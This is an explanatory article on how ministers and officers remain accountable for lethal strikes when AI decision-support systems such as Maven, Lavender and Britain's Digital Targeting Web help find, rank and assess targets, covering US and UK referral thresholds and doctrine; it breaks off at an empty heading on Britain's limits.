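# Ministerial accountability for lethal decisions made with algorithmic decision support

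## Ministers, officers and software in decisions to use lethal force

In a democracy the armed forces answer to a civilian politician, such as a defence minister in a parliamentary system or the secretary of defence in the United States. That politician must explain to elected representatives what the forces have done, including whom they have killed. Ministerial accountability for lethal decisions is this duty, along with the rules and customs that put it into practice. It rests on the old assumption that an identifiable person below the minister weighed the evidence and decided to attack.

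Software has complicated that assumption. Armed forces now use decision-support systems, programs that analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human but do not release weapons. The Maven Smart System helped generate and rank targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. Palantir built Maven, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude. A named person, the approver, still has to authorise each strike. The approver may be an officer or, for some strikes, a minister.

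An approver can refuse any target on the screen, but cannot consider targets that the software ranked too low to appear, or doubts that it filtered out. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a program that prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees. This can happen without any malfunction, because the programs are meant to simplify battlefield data when there is more of it than people can read.

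The War on the Rocks article makes the stronger claim that earlier technology mostly informed or carried out human decisions, whereas AI makes the decision itself. This overstates the role of any system whose recommendation a human can still reject, though how much depends on the approver's time and independent information. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting could move too fast for humans to check (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

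### Four kinds of responsibility

Calling someone "responsible" for a strike may mean at least four things. Suppose a program flags a warehouse as a weapons store because the traffic around it resembles the traffic at known stores. An officer approves the strike, a pilot drops the bomb, and the traffic turns out to have come from families sheltering inside.

The pilot, the officer, the engineer who chose the matching rule, and the program all caused the deaths, in the sense that each was part of what led to them. Causing the deaths does not by itself establish blame, and the pilot, though the most direct cause, may well be the least to blame.

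Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew, could have found out and could have done instead. An officer who had an hour and a second source of imagery, and used neither, seems much more blameworthy than one who had a minute and no other source. The software cannot deserve blame. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study of military software published with its own observations, the International Committee of the Red Cross insists that human beings bear ethical responsibilities and may not outsource them to software. Yet there may be cases where no human in the chain had enough knowledge or control to be blamed fairly. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

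Legal liability is responsibility that a court can enforce, by punishment or by an order to pay. It depends on a rule and on proof, so it does not always match blame. An officer who rushed a decision may be to blame without having committed a crime, and a state may owe reparation even though nobody in it behaved badly.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information, though some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined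 reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

Under this definition, a defence ministry that publishes a casualty figure has been transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone. A rule that sends a dangerous strike to a senior approver is not accountability either. Bovens would class it as control, which can operate before the event, while accountability is retrospective. The two help each other, since a forum that knows who approved a strike knows whom to call, but the forum still has to find out what happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a passage in which the political scientist Johan Olsen includes establishing facts and assigning causality in accountability itself. Both tasks are harder when software has shaped the approver's picture of the target.

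### Ministers and secretaries

A minister may have to account for the warehouse without having caused the deaths, deserved blame or incurred liability. This is a feature of parliamentary systems, in which voters delegate authority to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials. Bovens describes accountability as running back along the same chain, so the minister is a forum to which officials give account and an actor who gives account to parliament.

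In *The accountability of civil servants* (2012), the House of Lords Constitution Committee wrote that under the British principle of ministerial accountability, civil servants are fully accountable to ministers, and ministers are fully accountable to Parliament for everything their departments do or fail to do. Both Houses passed resolutions affirming this principle in 1997, which turned an unwritten convention into a parliamentary rule but not a statute. The *Ministerial Code*, the government's rules on ministers' conduct, contains the same duty and also requires ministers to comply with the law, including international law.

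In the classic case, Crichel Down, the agriculture minister Sir Thomas Dugdale resigned in 1954 after an inquiry into how his ministry had disposed of land. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* presents him as having resigned despite knowing nothing of his officials' actions. According to the Constitution Committee, however, Dugdale had been personally involved in the land dealings and appeared to have lost the confidence of his own backbenchers. The case is therefore poor evidence that ministers lose office over mistakes they knew nothing about.

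What lasted from it was a scheme that the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, laid down in the Commons debate:

- A minister must protect an official who carried out the minister's explicit order.
- The same goes for an official who acted properly within the minister's policy.
- Where an official makes a mistake that touches no important policy and no serious claim to individual rights, the minister accepts responsibility, promises a remedy and does not expose the official to public criticism.
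- Where an official does something reprehensible that the minister neither knew of nor approves, the minister need not defend it, but remains constitutionally responsible to Parliament for the fact that something went wrong.

Maxwell Fyfe had civil servants in mind, but a British defence secretary also answers for the armed forces. The warehouse strike fits Maxwell Fyfe's scheme badly. It is far too serious for the third category, and the fourth requires reprehensible conduct, which does not describe an officer who honestly relied on a faulty recommendation. If the officer followed the minister's policy on using the software, the second category would apply and the minister would have to defend the officer. In every case, the minister still has to tell Parliament what happened.

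Some politicians want to soften this by distinguishing accountability from responsibility. Lord Howard, a former home secretary, told the committee that ministers are accountable for everything within their department's remit but not responsible for all of it. Peter Riddell, then director of the Institute for Government, thought that debating the distinction caused confusion and had little practical use. The committee held that there is no constitutional difference between the terms. That seems right about what a minister owes Parliament, but it cannot settle who deserves blame, and Howard's distinction still applies to that question. The Institute for Government observes that, in practice, how Parliament treats a minister depends on who knew what and when, and on the remedy the minister offers.

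A more basic complaint is that the job is now too big for one person. Margaret Hodge, who then chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, pointed out that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape and that 34,000 people now did comparable work. Software that multiplies the number of possible strikes strengthens her argument. The Constitution Committee replied that if ministers could say they had not personally taken a decision, Parliament would get no answer, and it concluded that the convention "leaves no gaps". Under the convention a minister must always answer, but the answer can contain almost no information if the department lacks the facts. Overton (2026) raises this worry about Britain in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticising the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans more autonomous targeting.

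Ministerial accountability is weakest in its consequences. Parliament can demand an explanation, an apology or a remedy, or press for a resignation. But according to the Institute for Government, a vote of no confidence in a single minister has no formal effect, and the prime minister decides what follows from a breach of the Ministerial Code. Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary in 1982 over the failure to foresee Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, although the prime minister had not asked him to. In 2020, after an outcry over A-level grades that a statistical model had helped to set, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's top official left under government pressure. The education secretary stayed, and Parliament never got a clear account of who was ultimately responsible.

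The United States has no exact counterpart to any of this. The secretary of defence, whom the Trump administration has also styled secretary of war since September 2025, cannot sit in Congress. The president nominates the secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at will. By statute, the operational chain of command normally runs from the president through the secretary to the combatant commanders. Congress can summon the secretary to testify, withhold money and, at the extreme, impeach and remove the secretary. Formally, impeachment gives Congress more power over an individual than the House of Commons has, but Congress cannot bring down the administration by a vote of no confidence. The secretary therefore answers both to a president who can ask anything and act at once, but who may have ordered the operation in question, and to a Congress that is independent of the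 decision but has blunter tools.

### The officer's position

Officers answer to a commander, who can relieve them of their duties, and to military courts, which can imprison them. They answer chiefly for their own acts and orders and for failures to supervise subordinates, while a minister answers politically even for strikes the minister was not told about beforehand. A superior's order does not excuse an officer who carries out a plainly unlawful attack.

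Bovens calls the minister's position hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers to the outside world for everyone below. A criminal court comes closer to what he calls individual accountability, which judges people by what they contributed rather than by their rank. He thinks the individual approach is morally better for punishment, because a purely hierarchical one can impose a penalty out of proportion to anything the person at the top did. But the individual approach is hard to apply when so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which he and others call the problem of many hands. Decision-support systems add contributors, including engineers, suppliers and whoever prepared the data. A minister who personally approves a strike is accountable under both approaches.

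### The law that every approver must apply

A minister or officer who approves an attack must apply international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules are relevant to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm, including verifying the target.

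None of these can be reduced to a measurement. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) notes that states and experts still dispute how much participation that takes and how long the loss lasts. A program that classes a man as a combatant reduces this contested legal question to a label. Proportionality also requires judgement. Software can help forecast civilian deaths, but deciding whether they are "excessive" means weighing them against a military gain. The ICRC accepts that approvers may use such outputs and that good software could help them consider more of the available information. It also holds that a human must make the legal determination, and that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available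 sources.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

These three rules apply whatever technology an attacker uses. Most newer rule-making on military AI, however, has concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. If such a weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, so the same mistake causes harm only if that person believes it and acts on it.

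Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons and decision support in the targeting cycle, the military's planning sequence, which they condense into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in execution, but decision support can be used in any phase. However, Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in setting objectives more an aspiration than a fact.

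The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons does not depend on AI, since some people class landmines as autonomous. It can also depend on how a machine is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support can cross the boundary with no change in the hardware, if speed and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough) leave the operator passively approving whatever the system recommends.

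Rule-makers concentrated on autonomous weapons partly because diplomatic concern grew out of drone killings and advances in robotics. The 2013 United Nations report that set off the current talks seldom mentions AI. The expert group that has since met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a mandate limited to lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to decision support. National and treaty rules also tend to focus on weapons. The US defence department's directive on autonomy covers people who authorise or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The treaty duty to review new weapons for legality clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is doubtful whether it covers analytical software. A simpler reason is probably that a human formally makes the decision when using decision support, so the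 existing law on human decisions looks sufficient.

According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), states at the Geneva talks agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, ahead of a review conference scheduled for 16–20 November. In the opinion article *AI weapons systems are already here*, Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, complains that American and Russian lawyers weakened a provision requiring humans to review AI-developed targets before a strike. He also complains that the talks still do not focus on AI that picks targets for conventional weapons. Roth writes as an advocate, but his second point matches the expert group's mandate.

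The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted in 2023, applies to military AI generally, including decision support. It is not legally binding, but its endorsers, 54 states by West's count in September 2024, pledge to keep military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and to train the people who use it or approve its use.

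## How an AI recommendation reaches the person who approves a strike

By the time an approver sees a proposed target, other people and several programs have made most of the choices about it. Armed forces call the whole process targeting. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), describes it as a set of cycles at three levels. Governments set the aims of a campaign, headquarters turn those aims into plans, and units carry out the attacks.

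At the middle level, British forces follow NATO doctrine, which divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives and limits. Staff find and study possible targets, then match each one to a weapon or other means of dealing with it. The commander decides what to attack and assigns forces. A unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result to inform the next round.

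How much attention a target gets depends largely on how early staff identify it. In deliberate targeting, they identify it days or weeks ahead and have time for every phase. In dynamic targeting, they identify it during operations or less than a day before the attack, and have to do the same work in less time.

In the earlier example of a warehouse that a program mistook for a weapons store, the process that brings the target to the approver has eight steps: collection, matching against a database, nomination, ranking, choice of weapon, a collateral damage estimate (a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property), legal advice and approval. In practice, headquarters run some of these steps in parallel and repeat others.

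### Finding the warehouse

The warehouse first appears in satellite images, drone video of lorries and perhaps some intercepted calls. Analysts used to go through such material by eye. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and the Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, combines many kinds of data on one platform. Tollast and colleagues write that American forces use it to host, manage and even automate their targeting work.

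*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes older programs, which follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input, from newer ones, which learn statistical patterns from large datasets. How a newer program got from the data to its output is often hard to work out. An analyst may see that the program has flagged a warehouse but not which feature of the traffic data triggered the flag.

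People still decide what to watch and usually which sensors to send. Most of the doubts lost at this stage concern what nobody observed, because a map has no obvious way to display that. If a drone filmed the road for three days and no sensor looked inside the building, the screen shows only a building with a lot of traffic.

Radio signals bring a similar problem. Direction-finding equipment loses accuracy at long range, and an enemy can broadcast false signals, but the map still shows the source as a dot. Tollast and colleagues conclude that staff will need another kind of sensor to confirm a target unless it is somewhere remote and unpopulated. In their example of a Russian combined arms army, the headquarters alone would present at least 40 to 45 potential targets, and one such army recently had 170 drone crews as well. Everyone who wants to check a possible target is competing for the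 same scarce drones and satellites.

Software then compares the detection with the force's records. Armed forces keep libraries of known sites, a no-strike list of places they may not attack, and a restricted list of places they may attack only under certain conditions. Israel builds up its library before a war, and AI-enabled databases track and update thousands of entries.

Matching works well when the file is right, but a match with an out-of-date file does harm because it makes an uncertain new observation look like confirmation. If the warehouse did hold ammunition two years ago, for example, the traffic now seems to fit. An analyst should look up the age of the old entry, but the time available to do so varies enormously. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, American staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and they matched sites from the library in days,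 rather than the weeks or months this had taken in earlier conflicts. This comes from a Bloomberg investigation that a campaign group quotes in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

Software might also restore some of these doubts. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, several targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could catch a school that had opened on an old military site, but not families who had moved into a warehouse the week before.

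### Nomination and ranking

Nominating a target means formally proposing that the force attack it. At this step, the observation that a site has many lorries, as other weapons stores do, becomes a classification of the site as a weapons store. More doubt probably disappears here than at any other step.

Suppose analysts think each of three findings is 90 percent likely to be true: the traffic indicates weapons, the intercepted calls concern this building, and the information is still current. If the nomination depends on all three being true, and they are independent, the chance that it is right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. A file that lists the three findings and marks each "high confidence" makes the nomination look more certain than that.

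The best-known programs for this step are Israeli. One of these, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged using it, and describes it as a tool that automatically extracts intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation. The military says the aim is for the recommendation and the analyst's own identification to match.

Lavender assesses people, and much of what has been reported about it is disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender scored Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. By their account, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about one in ten was wrong. The army then allowed sweeping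 use of the program's lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

If the one-in-ten rate held across the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though marking someone was not the same as attacking them. The reported mistakes could arise because police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives had similar communication patterns to militants, or because a phone had changed hands. The length of the list also depended on the army's cut-off score, which the officers said changed. Anyone above the cut-off would reach the next step labelled "militant", whether their score was just above it or far above it.

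The Israeli military denies the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. By its account, Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and the military's rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal and military criteria. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what people did under pressure and the military described what its rules required. The interviews are anonymous, and the records needed to check them are not public. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that, for all such systems, it is difficult to identify what part the software played in a particular use of force without privileged access.

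A force with more target nominations than it can attack has to rank them. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. In NATO practice, a staff body, the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, manages the list of targets whose loss would hurt the enemy most. Software can score the candidates, and the board can override the scores.

Ranking hides targets that fall below the cut, and it also loses information about those that stay because it combines importance, certainty and urgency into a single order. The warehouse might rank fourth because it is a confirmed minor store or an unconfirmed major one, and an officer who sees only the rank cannot tell which. Rankings can also come to favour whatever sensors find easily. Tollast and colleagues cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting for drone crews can divert surveillance from supply hubs, which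 matter more.

### Choosing a weapon

Britain's Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect all these steps, and its most distinctive feature is how it would match targets to weapons. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as interconnected systems linking sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (whatever acts on the decision, such as a gun, an aircraft or a jammer). In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank. The system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon in the area.

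The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out a plan to combine data from many sources into near real-time pictures, with support for automation and machine learning. The government committed to a basic working version in 2026 and a targeting web in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from November 2026, found strong foundations but gaps in the implementation. Its recommendations included publishing the web's technical architecture and standards. It is unclear which kind of targeting comes first. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* found the effort concentrated on deliberate targeting, whereas Tollast and colleagues read the stated aims as a shift towards dynamic targeting.

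The Army fielded a prototype of Asgard, its contribution, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard under four-year contracts, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reported. The software covers the "Decide" stage of the "Sense-Decide-Effect" sequence. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ASGARD DECIDE component combines intelligence, operational planning and target data to support operational decisions, according to UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*.

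Ukraine already uses a comparable system, Delta, in war. Units plan and direct their fire with its Target Hub module. The Ukrainian government says Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, a figure POST repeats. A government at war has an incentive to give a high number, and the count leaves out mistaken strikes. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has confirmed that targeting models within Delta are trained on battlefield data. This should improve the models if somebody corrects the record when a strike is found to have hit the wrong target, but an uncorrected mistake could become a training example.

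When software recommends weapons for a target, people still choose between the options and order the attack, but the question has changed from whether to attack the target to what to attack it with. Tollast and colleagues note that a force could suppress an enemy headquarters near civilians by electronic attack instead of bombing it. If the software offers only nearby weapons, it won't prompt anyone to consider jamming the headquarters or watching it for another day. The researchers also describe a possible chain in which a drone investigates a satellite's detection and instantly sends coordinates to an artillery unit. Because no human would be involved, this would no longer be decision support.

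### Estimating the harm and taking legal advice

The collateral damage estimate looks like the most scientific part of the file. The published American method has up to five levels. Planners first check whether anything civilian lies within the area the weapon endangers. If so, they try a smaller weapon, a different fuse or a different angle of attack. If they still cannot avoid the danger, they estimate casualties at the final level. Software can do the blast calculations and test the alternatives much faster than a person could.

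However, people choose the inputs, and those for casualties include tables of how many people a given type of building normally holds by day and by night. Such a table would put hardly anyone in a warehouse at night, so the families sheltering there are counted only if somebody has seen them and added them. The method also does not reliably predict secondary explosions, which is a serious limitation when the target is a supposed weapons store. The approver may therefore receive a casualty estimate that is far too low for this warehouse, even though it would be correct for an ordinary one.

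More data could improve these estimates. Developers can also build civilian-protection tools into the software, but Tollast and colleagues say it remains unclear when, or whether, armed forces use them. Whatever the estimate, an authorised person must accept the remaining risk, and if the estimate is high enough, the decision may go to someone more senior.

The legal adviser reviews the proposed attack next, or works alongside the planners throughout, and advises the approver, who makes the decision. The adviser applies the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and checks that the attack fits the rules of engagement, which state when forces may use which capabilities. Software can instantly check a location against the no-strike list, but a building missing from that list is not necessarily a lawful target.

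An adviser can rarely reopen the intelligence. If the file lists a building as a weapons store, the adviser will mostly consider whether the force may bomb a weapons store at that hour with that bomb, not whether the building is one. Some of the practitioners who spoke to Tollast and colleagues also doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, often because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules.

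### What the approver receives

*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article written mainly from an American military perspective, sets out what an approver needs to make a reasonable targeting decision: a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment, the remaining uncertainties, and any alternative explanations. Analysts who follow professional standards should be able to supply all of this. For the warehouse, they might do so in four lines, noting three days of video of the road, no view inside, a two-year-old library entry, and displaced families as another possible reason for the traffic. Ideally, an approver who read those lines would ask for another look.

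Information can be lost before a recommendation reaches the person who approves the strike, even if nobody hides it. At each handover, a person or program passes on a conclusion without most of the reasoning behind it, and the next one treats that conclusion as data. Staff used to fill some of the gaps from memory and by talking to each other. According to Tollast and colleagues, integrated platforms reduce the number of targeting staff, and the newest technology promises to minimise or even eliminate the liaison between commands. In those conversations, somebody might mention that a phone mast the enemy uses also serves friendly civilians.

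A language model such as Claude, which ran inside Maven, adds another handover of information, though its exact role there is unclear. NDTV reports only that Anthropic provides AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for use in operations in Iran. When a language model condenses several reports into a paragraph, it may leave out a caveat. This is a general risk of machine summaries, not a documented fault in Maven.

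Drone Wars UK acknowledges that Palantir has repeatedly said its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Humans do approve the targets as long as they can refuse them, but whether they select them is more doubtful. If software found a warehouse, matched it, scored it and ranked it fourth on a list, the person who clicked on it selected it only in a limited sense.

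### From starting an attack to watching one

So far a person has had to act before anything happens. British and American planning documents both look towards something else.

The British evidence comes from slides. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Targeting Enterprise presented a set at an industry day for the Digital Targeting Web in March 2026. Tollast and colleagues quote one of the strategic principles in that set as "automation by default, human by exception". In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides it had obtained, which used the wording "autonomous by default, human by exception". "Automation" could mean that software fills in forms and moves files along, whereas "autonomous" suggests that it acts on its own.

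Even under the milder wording, where people step in only for exceptions, something has to recognise the exceptions, and presumably that will be software too. The software could miss dangerous cases that look ordinary. The warehouse would not have counted as an exception, because it looked like other weapons stores, had a low casualty estimate, and was not on any no-strike list.

The slogan also fits poorly with official policy, which is that Britain maintains "meaningful human control" or, in the ministry's more flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". That policy may be changing. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets.

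RUSI's sharpest criticism, published in August before the Bureau's story, was of a different principle from the same industry day: "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." Tollast and colleagues respond that this is a fundamental misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. Legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps that take extra time, even when they are automated.

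This criticism seems right, with one reservation. An automatic comparison with a no-strike list is much quicker than a phone call to headquarters, and if clear limits are agreed in advance, a commander may not have to ask. The slide makes sense if it means that the ministry should do such checks early and by machine, but not if it includes judging whether civilian harm would be excessive. That judgement depends on the particular attack, and somebody has to stop and make it. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales funded the RUSI paper, and Leonardo is among the companies with Asgard contracts, so the criticism is not one that favours the paper's sponsors.

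In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the US armed forces decide what to attack. The revision is unclassified but unpublished, so what outsiders know of it comes from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

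Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply is compatible with the chapter, because the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The same doctrine also contains warnings against over-reliance on AI output and an acknowledgement that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not include those guidelines.

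The Pentagon's investment is consistent with the new chapter. Its January 2026 AI strategy prioritised software agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. The department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has since announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

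Today, if nobody gets round to the warehouse file, there is no strike. If the officer's role changed from initiating the attack to monitoring it, the attack would go ahead unless somebody noticed a reason to stop it, so the officer's inattention would have the same effect as approval. If the AI initiates the attack itself, the system is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense of the term. But the doctrine still holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

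## Which strikes must go up to a minister or senior officer

An officer who approves a strike uses delegated authority. In Britain and the United States, the power to use force abroad usually passes from the head of government through the defence minister to commanders, who can delegate part of it to their subordinates. Each grant of authority has limits. A government could not run an air campaign of any size without this delegation, but it changes what a minister answers for. A defence secretary who never hears about a particular strike has still helped decide which officers may approve such strikes and when they must ask first.

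Most delegation happens through rules of engagement and target lists. Rules of engagement can specify which rank may authorize a particular weapon or type of attack. With a target list, a minister or senior commander approves a target or class of targets in advance, such as one bridge or every ammunition store in a region, and leaves the timing to others.

A referral threshold is the condition under which an approver must send the decision to someone more senior. It is usually a number of expected civilian deaths, but armed forces also refer some strikes that they expect to harm no civilians. Some targets, such as hospitals, dams and cultural sites, are referred because they have special legal protection. Others, such as embassies and power stations, are referred because bombing them may have consequences that a targeting officer is in no position to weigh. Strikes intended to kill a named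 person are also commonly referred, especially if the person leads a state. So are strikes in a country where the armed forces' own government has not said it is fighting, because they could start a conflict or breach another state's sovereignty.

Written formally, the rule is:

Refer the strike if Ĉ ≥ T, or if the target is in K.

Here Ĉ is the collateral damage estimate in expected civilian deaths, T is the referral threshold, and K is the list of strike categories that are always referred. Forces can use several values of T. A colonel might approve strikes with fewer than 5 expected deaths and a general those with fewer than 20, with the minister deciding the rest. T does not determine what is lawful. An attack that would kill two civilians for a trivial military gain is illegal even if T is 20, and the officer has to recognise this because the rule does not test for it.

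### American thresholds

A strike that reaches the fifth and last level of the American collateral damage method generally needs approval from someone more senior. At that level, planners estimate casualties roughly by multiplying the floor area the weapon endangers by the number of people per unit of area and the share of those people likely to become casualties.

Suppose a bomb endangers 1,000 square metres of flats, the planners' table gives four people per 100 square metres at night, and the planners expect a quarter of those people to become casualties. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.25, or 10 casualties. If the database lists the same building as an empty store, the population density is zero and so is the estimate.

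American forces used to compare the result with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, another name for T. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they expected to exceed it. According to press reports that year, commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved all of them. His approval may have been a formality, or commanders may have dropped their weaker proposals before they reached him. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the value varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. It was sometimes zero, so a strike expected to kill even one civilian needed senior approval.

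In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a paper for a military AI commission set up by the Dutch government, Dorsey (2025) objects to these values because a force could go ahead with a strike if the estimate fell below the cut-off, without asking anyone higher or taking further steps to establish that the strike was legal. She also warns of anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgements towards it. A commander who starts with a software estimate of eight deaths may stay close to eight even when new information suggests a different number.

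A cut-off only told commanders when to ask for approval, never what the law allowed. This is the usual defence of cut-offs, but it does not answer Dorsey's point about how people use numbers under pressure. If the cut-off is 30, an estimate of 29 probably looks more acceptable than it would with no cut-off. By 2018 the Pentagon had found the cut-off values ineffective and dropped them from its doctrine, though a commander's orders can still set a limit for a particular operation.

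### The president's own rules

Successive US presidents have themselves set the rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside recognised battlefields. Under Barack Obama, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would neither kill nor injure non-combatants. In the formula, T was close to zero, and an estimate above T normally stopped the strike instead of sending it to a higher authority.

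The president first approved an operational plan. Under that plan, the head of the agency proposing a strike could approve the killing of a named person only if the other relevant department heads all agreed, and only after notifying the president. The agency head could not delegate this power. The president made the decision when the departments disagreed and the agency still wanted to go ahead, when the person was an American, or when a fleeting opportunity called for something outside the plan.

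The White House rules of 2013 also required each nomination to include a profile that noted gaps in the intelligence and any contradictory reports, details that ranked target lists tend to leave out. Senior officials had to consider credible information that cast doubt on the case. After a strike, the agency had 48 hours to report what it had done, including any harm to civilians.

Donald Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). The new rules kept the near-certainty standard for non-combatants but moved most decisions to lower levels. The president still had to approve action against any terrorist group that no earlier proposal covered, along with some other cases that remain secret. Each proposal set out how far decisions would be delegated and how often operations were expected, and did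 not need to distinguish named individuals from other targets. Agencies had 14 days to report after an operation or campaign.

Joe Biden tightened the rules again in 2022. According to Kokotakis's (2023) summary on the legal site Lawfare, strikes on suspected militants outside Iraq and Syria now needed the president's permission and near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The administration notified Congress of the change, as a statute requires, in the White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022).

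In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that loosened the rules again. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that it gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and reduced oversight from the executive branch. Hegseth confirmed the story, writing "Correct." A White House spokesman, Brian Hughes, said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025) that the administration would not let "Biden-era bureaucracy" stop soldiers doing their job. A senior defence official told CBS News anonymously that the quicker process could weaken terrorist groups faster, but that it also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

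Between 2013 and 2022, presidents changed who decided on strikes more than they changed the standard for civilian harm. It is unclear whether the near-certainty standard survived 2025, because the directive is not public. These rules apply to a small number of strikes on suspected terrorists, so they would not have required the president to review each of the thousand or so targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

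### Britain's unpublished limits

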